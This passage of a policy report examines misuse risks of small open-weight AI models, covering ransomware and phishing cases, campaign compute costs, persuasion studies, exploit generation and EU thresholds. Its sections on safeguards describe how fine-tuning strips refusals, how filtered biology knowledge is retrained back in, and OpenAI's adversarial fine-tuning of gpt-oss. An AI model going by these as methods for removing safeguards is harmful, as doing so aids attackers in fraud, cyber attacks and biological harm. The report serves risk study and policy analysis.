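A month later the security company ESET announced that it had found what it called the first AI-powered ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Researchers at New York University then explained that they had built the program, PromptLock, as a prototype for a study. It used gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models, which fits on a gaming graphics card. PromptLock is evidence that a small model can be used in an attack under test conditions, but it had no known victims and doesn't show that criminals have used a small model this way.

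In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, had fine-tuned a 13B Llama model to make ChatBIT, a chatbot for military intelligence. Meta said its terms prohibited this. The researchers did not say whether the army had put ChatBIT into service, and no harm is known to have followed. Llama itself added little risk, because the researchers could have used one of the similarly sized Qwen models that Alibaba was already publishing.

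Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports a possible, more recent case. According to the article, researchers at the security company Dream found in August 2026 that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The article does not name the model or give its size, and the model may not have been open-weight, since open-source agent software can run a closed model.

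### Why the record on criminals is thin

Nobody can watch what people do with downloaded models, so the shortage of documented criminal cases is weak evidence that criminals don't use them. Because OpenAI could see its users' accounts, it learned that state-backed hackers were using its models and shut their accounts down. Puri points out that such shutdowns give attackers a reason to switch to models that run offline. Casper and colleagues cite research that identified open-weight models fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks, although the existence of these models doesn't show that anyone has used them to harm people.

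Fraud statistics do little to fill this gap. Puri, a researcher at the American institute RAND, cites three:

- The FBI counted $2.9 billion in losses from business email fraud in 2023.
- The security company SlashNext reported a 1,265% rise in phishing between October 2022 and September 2023.
- In a survey by McAfee, another security company, a quarter of American adults said they had experienced an AI voice scam or knew someone who had.

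The first two figures cover attacks of every kind, whether or not they used AI. ChatGPT came out during SlashNext's twelve months, but many other things affect the number of phishing attacks, so the timing is weak evidence that AI had an effect. An appendix to Puri's paper describes voice cloning as "affecting" about 25% of Americans, but McAfee's figure doesn't mean that a quarter of Americans were targets. Both security companies sell protection against these attacks. Reports rarely identify the model, as Puri acknowledges, so none of these figures can separate attacks that used small models from those that used large ones.

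### What would a campaign cost in computing?

Since few cases are documented, Puri instead estimated what a small group could do. He defined "low-compute" models as those with fewer than 30 billion parameters, slightly below the 40 billion that fit on the newest gaming cards.

Puri began with benchmark results for more than 5,000 open models on Hugging Face's leaderboard, which scores models on six tests, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and a set of mathematics problems. For each date, he took all the models that beat a given average score and found the size that a quarter of them fell below. For a threshold of 35%, that size shrank about tenfold in a year. The highest average on the leaderboard was 52%, so 35% was respectable but not exceptional. The year probably ended around May 2025, when Puri consulted most of his online sources.

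The tenfold fall is close to the twelvefold fall a year that the densing law implies, and that estimate came from a different method. But Puri's measure can drop even when no smaller model has reached the score. If users upload thousands of fine-tuned copies of one good small model, the lowest quarter moves towards that model's size. Puri also warns that developers may have tuned models to these tests. None of the six tests measures skill at fraud or deception.

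For the second part of the study, he simulated four campaigns based on real events.

| Campaign | Based on | What the models had to generate |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | A 2015 fraud that cost the network-equipment company Ubiquiti more than $46 million | 2,500 to 25,000 emails of 100 to 500 tokens |
| Disinformation | About 65,000 tweets from 13,000 automated accounts around the Brexit referendum | 50,000 to 100,000 posts of 50 to 100 tokens |
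| Voice cloning | Phone scams in which a copy of a relative's voice asks for money | A spoken reply within one or two seconds |
| Fake nudes | DeepNude | 75,000 to 150,000 images |

Puri measured how much computation each type of text, image and sound took on a V100, a 2017 data-centre GPU that could run LLaMA-13B, and added up the amounts. He repeated the calculation many times with different message lengths, image sizes and models of 2 to 30 billion parameters. He then widened the range tenfold in both directions to allow for extra steps, such as researching a victim, and for more efficient software.

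For every campaign, a single V100 or an Apple M2 Ultra, a chip in desktop Macs, could handle a large part of the estimated range. Ten V100s would be enough for even the highest estimates for all four campaigns, and Puri says that ten cost a few thousand dollars second-hand. American export controls covered neither chip at the time.

The text campaigns look even cheaper at hosted prices. The largest version of the disinformation campaign would use 10 million tokens, and the largest phishing campaign 12.5 million. Tinker charged $0.40 per million tokens to generate text with an 8B model, so the campaigns would cost about $4 and $5. With a large hosted model at $5 per million tokens, they would still cost only about $50 and $63.

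### Computing was not the obstacle

These sums are small enough to cast doubt on what the simulation can prove. If a campaign costs $5 with a small model and $60 with a large one, the cost of computing was never what stopped criminals. The Brexit accounts and the Ubiquiti fraudsters operated without language models.

Other parts of the work are harder. In Puri's phishing simulation, the attacker already has access to the necessary corporate email accounts. The disinformation campaign needs readers who pay attention and thousands of accounts that the platform doesn't notice and delete. Puri writes that the Brexit campaign may have influenced the result, but he doesn't estimate how many votes it changed. He also dates the campaign to 2017, although the referendum was in June 2016.

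Puri writes that it is "not totally proven" that models of this size could carry out the campaigns, but he expects that they soon will be able to if they can't already. The simulation therefore shows that almost anyone could get the hardware, but it doesn't show that the attacks would succeed.

He also concluded that every ordinary use of AI he compared with the campaigns took more computing than any of them. This doesn't fit his own figures. According to his table, a day of call transcription for a 20-person call centre takes at most 10¹⁴ operations. At two operations per parameter for each token, the smallest version of the disinformation campaign takes about 10¹⁶, or 10¹⁵ after his tenfold allowance for efficient software. His conclusion fits heavy workloads better, such as training a recommendation system, which takes between 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹. Harmful and harmless uses clearly overlap in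 the computing they need, so little can be inferred about someone's intentions from the amount they use.

The main advantage of small models for criminals is that they can run them without a provider. A criminal who uses a hosted model risks losing the account in the middle of a campaign, and leaves records that investigators can request. Price matters less, because hosted models have become cheap too. Puri notes that OpenAI charged $120 per million tokens of output for a version of GPT-4 in early 2023, and about a fifteenth of that for the comparable GPT-4.1. A private model could save a lot of labour for a gang that would otherwise have to write thousands of messages by hand or hire people who speak the victims' language, though no study here has measured how much.

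### Can people tell?

Puri collected several experiments on whether material from small models is convincing. In one, people shown realistic faces from StyleGAN2, an image model with fewer than a billion parameters, recognised them as fakes only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In another, listeners spotted about 60% of artificial voice clips from similarly small models. These results make the marginal risk of impersonation more plausible, but people in an experiment know that some of the material is fake. A parent who gets a distressed call in their child's voice may be less suspicious, or may check by ringing the child back.

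The evidence on phishing is less direct. Puri cites a study in which emails from Claude 3.5, a large hosted model, persuaded people as well as emails by human experts did. Puri argues that several open models of up to 32 billion parameters have since overtaken Claude 3.5 on the LM Arena website, but a good chat rating doesn't show that a model can write convincing phishing emails.

### Political persuasion

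One large experiment on persuasion did include small models. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 language models write short arguments on ten American policy questions, such as whether to abolish the electoral college. Twenty-two were open models with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. The other two were GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, hosted models that were among the best of the time.

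The team fine-tuned all the open models with LoRA on the same 10,000 general instructions, so that differences in developers' final training would not distort the comparison. It did not train any of them to persuade. Then 25,982 American adults each read one message from a model, one from a human writer, or nothing, and rated their agreement with the policy from 0 to 100.

Messages from a model of average size moved readers by 5.8 points, and each tenfold increase in model size added only about 2.9 points. Qwen1.5-7B and Llama-2-13B were about as persuasive as the two hosted models, and no model was significantly more persuasive than the human writers.

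Hackenburg and colleagues also examined why larger models were more persuasive. Models persuaded better when they wrote clear sentences, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side, which the smallest models often failed to do. None of the other features the researchers measured, including message length, reading difficulty, and moral and emotional language, predicted persuasiveness. Once they adjusted for the smallest models' failures, size no longer made a significant difference. A good 7B model writes coherently enough to achieve most of the persuasive effect of larger models.

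The result for 7B models is less certain than the size of the experiment suggests, because only about 350 people read messages from each of the smaller models. The experiment could easily have missed a difference of a few points. 2.9 points is half the average effect, which is more than the team implies by calling the largest models "barely more persuasive". The sample leaned towards Democrats and women. Participants gave their opinions straight after reading, so the study doesn't show whether the effect lasted.

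Puri cites the 2025 journal version as showing that 7B models were more persuasive than a human control group. The 2024 preprint doesn't support this, because its control group saw no message and the small models were not significantly more persuasive than the human writers. The added risk is therefore cheaper and more plentiful propaganda, not more persuasive arguments.

Hackenburg and colleagues warned that models trained for persuasion might do better, and that larger models might have an advantage in long conversations that tests of 200-word messages can't show. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, cites a later study in which further training let a smaller open model match or beat a much larger leading model at persuasion. If other teams confirm this, having only a small model will do little to limit a determined propagandist.

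### How far can open models go in cyber attack?

The most advanced attack that researchers have demonstrated with an open model used one of the largest such models. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), a team at Epoch AI tested whether Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could turn a Firefox security fix into a working exploit in the days between Mozilla publishing the fix and users receiving it. During that time, anyone can study the fix and work out what was wrong.

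GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each attack would have let an attacker read files on a person's computer, possibly including saved passwords, if the person merely opened a web page. The model had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest attempt took 12. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

The marginal risk is much easier to see here than with phishing. According to Ament and colleagues, few people could carry out such attacks before, because they took either a lot of time and expertise or special access to the best closed models. Now someone with $1,000 and no such access might be able to. The team used only information that was public at the time and designed the experiment to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources.

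That description is somewhat generous, because the team spent more than $100,000 on preparation and testing before it got the cost down to $1,000 per attack. A criminal would have to repeat part of that work. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome browser failed after about $100,000 of computing. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also depended on a second, unpublished flaw. The team reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

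Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 support the same conclusion. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the model produced complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on a benchmark based on part of Chrome, compared with 56 for Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview. On another test, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4% of 100 tasks, while the earlier GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

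Anthropic also gave a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, public information about two known Chrome flaws. The model combined them into a working attack for $20.40, with eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of a person's attention. This is consistent with Epoch AI's failure with Chrome, since both flaws were already known and the test doesn't show that the attack would work on an up-to-date browser. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in the case for closed models, but its results agree with those of Epoch AI, which doesn't sell models.

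Neither model is small. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters and the Flash version has 320 billion, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Even Flash has eight times as many parameters as fit on the newest gaming card. Epoch AI's costs were still low because the team could pay hosting companies to run the model. A criminal with little money can do the same, as long as the hosting company doesn't notice or doesn't care.

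If the densing law held for hacking, a model with GLM-5.3's abilities would fit on a gaming graphics card around October 2027, though open models' weakness on long tasks could delay this. AISI, Epoch AI and Anthropic ran their published tests on much larger models, so there is no good measurement of what a 30B model can do against a real, well-defended program. LameHug and PromptLock show only that models of that size can write useful commands inside an attack that people have planned.

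### Biology

The evidence on biological weapons is weaker still. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found the research insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models, and Puri's simulations did not cover biology. OpenAI judged that gpt-oss-120b stayed below its "High" risk level in biology even after the company fine-tuned it for misuse, but that model is three times too large to fit on a gaming graphics card.

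Small models store a limited number of facts, which is probably a disadvantage in biology. If a small model looks up published information instead, its risk should be compared with that of a person using only a search engine. The marginal risk is only what the model adds by explaining or combining what that person could already find.

To settle this, a study would need to compare two groups of people without specialist training on the same harmless stand-in tasks, one using a small model and web search and the other using web search alone. It would also have to include laboratory work, because people who produce good written answers may not be able to carry them out. As Puri notes, a person with a design for a virus would still need access to a laboratory to make it.

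## Can safeguards hold in a model that anyone can alter?

Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that people who download a model can cheaply fine-tune those refusals away. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data is much harder to undo. But it works only for harms that depend on specialised knowledge, and users can still give the model the missing information.

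### What ends with the download

Besides training a model to refuse, a company that hosts it can watch for abuse, block customers, filter requests and answers, and repair or withdraw a faulty model for everyone at once. Casper and colleagues point out that these measures work only while the company controls the computers the model runs on. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but users can choose not to run it.

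A developer can also publish a corrected version, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that this helps only if people choose to install it. The Chinese organisation Concordia AI wrote the framework with Z.ai, the company behind the GLM models, so one of the leading open-weight developers accepts this point. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) similarly acknowledged on the day of release that the company would be unable to add protections later or revoke access.

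Altered models spread the same way as the originals. Casper and colleagues report that people have published thousands of text models fine-tuned to disable safeguards. Someone who wants an unrestricted model therefore doesn't need the skill to make one.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that restricting open models misses the real weakness, because many companies let customers fine-tune hosted models too. Researchers have weakened the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own service. Hosted models are therefore not necessarily safe, but the hosting company can still inspect the training data, as OpenAI did when it blocked the dangerous medical advice, and delete the altered model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) accepts that hosted models share the problem, but argues that removing safeguards is far cheaper, and irreversible, once the weights are public.

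### OpenAI's worst-case test

A developer can't take a model back after release, so it needs to know beforehand what other people could turn the model into. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested this for gpt-oss. The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise and more than a million dollars' worth of GPU time, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They then used OpenAI's best training methods to make gpt-oss-120b as capable as possible in biology and cyber attack. The altered model almost never refused a request and kept its general abilities.

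For biology, the team trained the model on specialist data and gave it a web browser. They compared it with a version of o3, one of OpenAI's hosted models, that did not refuse requests. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology benchmarks and did worse on the other three. On four tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

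The cyber training made little difference. The team trained the model on 264 hacking exercises like those that students and hobbyists solve in competitions, then tested it on professional-level ones. Its score rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks, every model failed every time unless the team gave it hints. Most of the failures happened mainly because the model managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too soon on approaches that might have worked, rather than because it lacked hacking knowledge.

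OpenAI made two arguments for releasing gpt-oss. The first was that even the altered model stayed below the High level, as its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded after reviewing the tests. The second was that the release would add little to what people could already download. The altered model was generally the strongest open model in biology, and on SecureBio's tests it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. But on most benchmarks, at least one existing open model scored nearly as high. The team did not fine-tune the rival models for misuse, so the comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss added.

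Few other developers have published anything similar. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3. Only the gpt-oss documentation reported tests of what the model could do after harmful fine-tuning. The other developers may have run such tests without publishing them.

### What the test left out

Wallace and colleagues list several ways they may have underestimated an attacker. Their training sets were fairly small, and they gave the model only basic tools. They also did not try restoring the biology text that OpenAI filtered out of the original training data. Most of the tests used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones, so a score is only a rough measure of how much the model would help in a real attempt.

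The test also covers only the methods of August 2025, while the weights will stay public for years. Better training data, fine-tuning methods or tools could later make gpt-oss more capable, and OpenAI would be unable to respond. But an attacker in late 2026 would probably start from a newer and stronger open model, so later improvements matter most for whichever open model is strongest at the time.

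The team ran the main tests on gpt-oss-120b rather than the 20B version because the larger model is more capable. That makes sense for finding an upper limit, since the 20B model is unlikely to be dangerous in biology if the 120B model is not. But gpt-oss-20b is the one that fits on a gaming graphics card, and the study gives no measurement of what it could do after the same training.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

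Since fine-tuning mainly brings out what a model already knows, a model that never learned about a dangerous subject should be harder to misuse. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several 6.9B models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. One learned from ordinary text. For the others, the team first removed documents related to biological weapons, using a filter with two steps:

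1. Software searched every document for terms on a list, such as "pathogen". More than 90% of the documents contained few or none of them and went straight into the training data.
2. A small language model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, read the remaining documents and rejected those that seemed to contain dangerous knowledge.

The two-step filter used less than 1% as much computation as training the model. The strictest version skipped the second step and discarded every document the word search flagged, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training.

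To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of harmless facts that stand in for dangerous knowledge. The test was partly guessable, since always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder version in which the model could not compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and basic biology hardly changed.

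The team then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by training them on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best earlier protections.

This is a big improvement, but a model can still be altered. The 300 million tokens were about 0.05% of the amount used in the original training, and the attack took 17 hours on two GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can run a short attack can run a longer one for little extra money. They think good training data would be harder to get, since WMDP's creators spent more than $200,000 on their datasets and tests, and truly dangerous material would take rarer expertise. But nobody knows how good an attacker's data would have to be.

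### When the user supplies the information

A model can use a fact that the user puts in the prompt, even if it didn't learn that fact in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary with each question. Adding circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, stopped the models from using the summaries this way. But no combination of defences worked when the team both fine-tuned the model and supplied the summaries.

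How much this matters depends on how hard the right papers are to find. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and models may likewise search better in fields they were trained on. If so, filtering a field out of the training data would still make a model with web access less useful to an attacker. They knew of no study that had tested this on large models.

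### Which harms can filtering prevent?

Filtering training data seems to work for scientific knowledge but not for bad behaviour in general. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which models trained without toxic or otherwise harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate after safety training than unfiltered ones. The team's explanation is that precise scientific facts appear in a small share of documents, while a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive or to agree to a harmful request.

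By the same reasoning, filtering would do little against phishing or propaganda, which mostly need fluent writing. Hacking is hard to filter for another reason. Attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge about software, so removing it would also make the model worse for people who repair software. Even in biology, filtering may have side effects that have not been measured. O'Brien and colleagues left virology out of their tests of general ability because it overlaps with the dangerous subjects, and a virology laboratory might find a filtered model much less useful.

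How well the method works also depends on how thoroughly developers apply it. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out hazardous biosecurity material and used only about half of several biology datasets. Yet Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not made the same cuts. A model trained on half a dataset may still learn most of what it would from the whole. A developer's statement that it filtered the training data therefore means little unless it also reports how much it removed and what knowledge remains in the model. The documentation for six of the ten model families that Casper and colleagues checked mentioned selecting data for safety, but the documentation for Qwen3 and Gemma 3 covered it in three sentences at most.

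Filtering has to happen before the original training, so it can't protect models that people have already downloaded. It also leaves the decision to the few companies that can afford to train a model from scratch. A company that distils its models would probably need to filter the teacher's answers as well. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were weak by current standards. Larger models may infer the missing facts from harmless text, and Casper and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem.

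### Other attempts at tamper resistance

Methods for making a finished model resist alteration have done much worse. Casper and colleagues report that the developers of these methods often claim resistance to thousands of harmful training examples. But when other researchers tested the methods, the best held for only several hundred training steps. The few that lasted longer than most tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. None of the developers of the ten model families documented any training of this kind.

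O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about dangerous biology to the training data, hoping this would make a model harder to retrain than filtering alone would. They found no convincing benefit, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' test scores. The team suspects that the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

### Losing safeguards by accident

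People can weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets made models more likely to answer dangerous requests. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes the same problem among well-meaning users. Unlike emergent misalignment, this weakening can happen without harmful examples in the training data.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as a stand-in for ordinary business use. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, and the knowledge it had suppressed came back. The filtered models showed no such change, because they had no hidden knowledge for the training to restore.

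The harm from weaker refusals depends on who uses the fine-tuned model. If a hospital fine-tunes a model to find fractures in radiology reports, and only its own software sends requests, weaker refusals will probably do no harm. They matter much more in an assistant for the public, such as a health app or a chatbot in a local language. The original model's safety results may no longer apply after fine-tuning, so the developer of such an assistant needs to repeat the tests.

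### Does small size help?

A small model contains less knowledge, which limits the harm it can do after someone removes its safeguards. OpenAI's scores for the two gpt-oss models, all at the highest reasoning setting, show where size matters.

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 92.5% | 91.7% |
| GPQA Diamond, doctoral-level science | 80.1% | 71.5% |
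| HealthBench, realistic health conversations | 57.6% | 42.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, very hard expert questions | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 19.0% | 17.3% |

The smaller model is almost as good at mathematics but clearly worse at science and health. Tools such as web search narrowed the gap on Humanity's Last Exam from 4.0 points to 1.7, so a small model's limited knowledge is a weaker safeguard when it can look things up.

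Small models are also easier to alter. Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open models take so much computing power and expertise to fine-tune and run that mainly well-resourced attackers can misuse them. A model that fits on a gaming graphics card has no such barrier. The barrier for large models is lower than this argument suggests, though, because people can rent computing power or download a copy that someone else has altered.

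Small size therefore probably limits misuse most in biology, where an attacker needs a lot of specialised knowledge. It does little to limit phishing, propaganda or fake sexual images, because small models already produce these well enough. The ease of altering the models matters more for these uses.

The protection in biology may not last. Wallace and colleagues warned that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models could reach the High level. As a precaution, OpenAI had already begun treating one hosted system, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology in July 2025. If models that run on a gaming card are 10 to 16 months behind the frontier, they would have matched ChatGPT Agent's general capability between May and November 2026. They are probably further behind in biological knowledge, but only a worst-case test of a current small model could show by how much.

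## What can governments and developers do when a model fits on one machine?

The EU decides which AI models need the strictest safety checks mainly by how much computation went into training them, and models that fit on one machine almost always fall below its threshold. Governments and developers have other options, such as rules on harmful uses, staged release and better defences. Most of these work better for large models than for small ones, and none can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

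### The EU's two thresholds

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most advanced models. It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a much lower threshold of 10²³ operations, roughly what developers use to train a one-billion-parameter model on a lot of text. The Commission normally treats a model above this threshold as "general-purpose" if it can generate language, images or video. Its developer must document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been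 able to fine developers since August 2026. Amendments to the Act in July 2026 left these duties in place, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

The table compares several models with the two thresholds. The figures for LLaMA-7B and the two hypothetical models come from the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, which the Commission also gives for dense models.

| Model | Training compute | Above 10²³? | Above 10²⁵? |
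|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 4.0 × 10²² | no | no |
| Llama 3 8B | 7 × 10²³ | yes | no |
| DeepSeek-V3 (about 670B, 37B active) | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | yes | no |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | yes | no |
| Hypothetical 30B model, 30 trillion tokens | 5.4 × 10²⁴ | yes | no |
| Hypothetical 40B model, 36 trillion tokens | 8.6 × 10²⁴ | yes | no |

A 30B model trained on 30 trillion tokens uses just over half the computation that would put it in the top group, and it would need about 56 trillion tokens to reach that threshold. The last row combines 36 trillion tokens, the most in any of the Commission's worked examples, with the largest model size that fits on a gaming card, and the result is still below the threshold. DeepSeek-V3 is also below it, so the threshold can miss very large open models too.

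Below 10²⁵, developers who publish a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to prepare the technical documentation, but they still need the copyright policy and the data summary. Muse Glimmer and Qwen3.8-27B should qualify because they use the Apache 2.0 licence. The first LLaMA would not, because its licence ruled out commercial use, and neither would Llama 2, whose licence required very large companies to ask for permission.

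The Commission can also put a model that is below the threshold into the top group, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. But the model's capabilities or impact must be equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and that standard rises as the best models improve. A small model that matches last year's best models would probably fail the capability test, even if those models were already dangerous. The extra duties would also begin only when the Commission told the developer of its decision, and by then people might have downloaded thousands of copies.

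### Does a distilled model's teacher count?

A student model's total includes the computation used to generate its training examples, even those the developer throws away, unless the examples are publicly available. It does not include the computation used to train the teacher model. If the developer starts from existing weights, it must also count the computation that produced them.

Generating the examples adds very little computation. DeepSeek used R1 to write about 800,000 examples for its distilled models. If each example ran to 10,000 tokens and DeepSeek discarded nine for every one it kept, generating them all would have taken about 6 × 10²¹ operations. That is less than 0.2% of what Alibaba used to train Qwen2.5-32B, the model DeepSeek started from.

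Counting the teacher's training compute would not have changed the outcome here. Training DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B took about 6.9 × 10²⁴ operations in total, which is below the threshold, although R1's reasoning training would add some more. Counting the teacher could matter for a small model with a much larger teacher, such as a closed frontier model.

### Who is responsible for a modified model?

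Someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes legally responsible for the new version if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. The Commission expects a change that large to alter the model's abilities or risks significantly. But the new duties usually cover only the modification, and include documenting the changes and the added training data.

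Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less computation than this limit. Fine-tuning LLaMA-7B to make Alpaca took about 0.03% as much GPU time as training LLaMA-7B. Reaching a third of the original training computation would have meant training on about 330 billion more tokens, nearly nine times as many as Google used to turn PaLM into Minerva. If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much computation the original took, the limit for a model outside the top group is a third of 10²³ operations, which is about 60,000 hours on an A100, or roughly $100,000 at $1.60 an hour.

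The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents this as a benefit, because most developers can adapt models without taking on new legal duties. Otherwise, a hospital with a fine-tuned 4B model would have the paperwork of an AI company. But the rule is based on the size of a modification, and even a small one can be dangerous. The attack that taught the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* about hazardous biology used about 0.05% as many tokens as their original training, and would have needed 600 times as many to reach the limit.

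The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the criterion and describes it as mainly forward-looking. A lower limit would cover more companies and universities, but someone who removes a model's safeguards to commit a crime is unlikely to register the modified model with a regulator.

### Would a lower threshold work?

The EU could lower its threshold of 10²⁵ training operations until it covered small models. A threshold of 10²³ would have covered at least 201 models in July 2025, and possibly another 126, according to Epoch AI's count in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. All their developers would have had to do the testing and reporting now required only for the most advanced models. Many small developers could not afford anything like OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss. The lower threshold would still not cover LLaMA-13B, which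 took 7.8 × 10²² operations to train.

Any fixed training compute threshold also becomes outdated as training methods improve. If efficiency rises 6-fold a year, a developer can match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations using about 1.7 × 10²⁴ after one year and 2.8 × 10²³ after two. The threshold would have to fall every year to keep marking the same level of ability.

At the moment, the pressure is probably to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass 10²⁵, and that experts and EU governments had asked for an update. The Commission had not committed to one, although LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. If the threshold is meant to pick out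 only the most advanced models, it needs to rise as training budgets grow, which would leave small models even further below it.

A compute threshold is a reasonable way to decide which new models deserve the closest attention, since a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins. But it doesn't work well for identifying models that could help someone commit fraud, because even very small models can already help with it.

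### Export controls on chips

The United States restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips, partly to stop others from training dangerous models or running them at large scale. These controls matter most for work that needs thousands of chips. Puri accepts that they can limit harms that grow with computing power, such as mass surveillance and swarms of automated drones.

Export controls do little about someone who runs a small model on one machine. None of the MacBook chips that Puri examined was under export control, and Apple sells them around the world. The controls also don't apply to criminals inside the United States. Governments could restrict weaker chips too, but Puri found that harmful campaigns need no more computing than much ordinary business and academic work. By his estimate, the computing for one biomedical experiment could produce hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic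 content. Controls strict enough to stop a phishing gang would therefore also stop laboratories and call centres, and he expects they would hurt chip makers and strain relations between countries.

Export controls could still affect small models indirectly, by limiting who can train the large models they learn from. That would slow the spread of new abilities, but it would not affect models that are already public.

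### Rules on harmful uses

A government can also ban harmful uses of AI, whatever the size of the model. From 2 December 2026, the EU prohibits companies from selling or supplying AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, unless the systems have adequate safeguards against generating them. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that the ban also covers people who use AI systems for these purposes. The ban targets the clearest harm small models have done so far. No compute threshold would have covered the program behind DeepNude.

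The ban covers general-purpose image, video and audio models as well as apps built to undress people in photographs, according to *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The firm advises developers to filter their training data and to check both requests and outputs. Users can switch off the checks on a model they download, but the data filtering is hard to undo. It is unclear how regulators will decide whether a downloadable model has adequate safeguards.

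The ban also can't stop someone who already has a suitable model at home. The police would have to find that person, as they would anyone with other abuse material. Companies that advertise and sell such tools are much easier to find, so the ban may still make the tools harder for casual users to get.

### Licences and hosting platforms

A licence can forbid dangerous uses, and the Commission lets developers include proportionate safety restrictions without losing the open-source exemption. But a licence works only if the developer finds the violation and can take the user to court. *Beyond the Binary* gives the example of Meta, whose ban on military use did not stop Chinese military researchers from building on Llama. Licences have more effect on people who want to stay within the law, such as the Stanford team behind Alpaca.

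Governments could also regulate the websites that distribute models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's provider is the developer who uploads it, not the site that hosts it, so Hugging Face doesn't take on a provider's duties for the models its users share. A government could require such sites to check who uploads a model, remove versions made for abuse, or ask for safety tests before listing a popular model.

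Hugging Face has far too many models for people to inspect. It could focus on the most popular ones, but a model altered for a specific crime might have only a few dozen users. Removing a model also doesn't delete the copies people already have, as with LLaMA and DeepNude. Platform rules would mainly make harmful models harder to find.

Companies that host models for customers have more control. Few criminals could run a model as large as GLM-5.3 at home, so a hosting company that watches for abuse can cut many of them off. This works less well for small models. The makers of LameHug, for example, could have run their 32B model on one gaming graphics card instead of using a host.

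### Limits on distilling closed models

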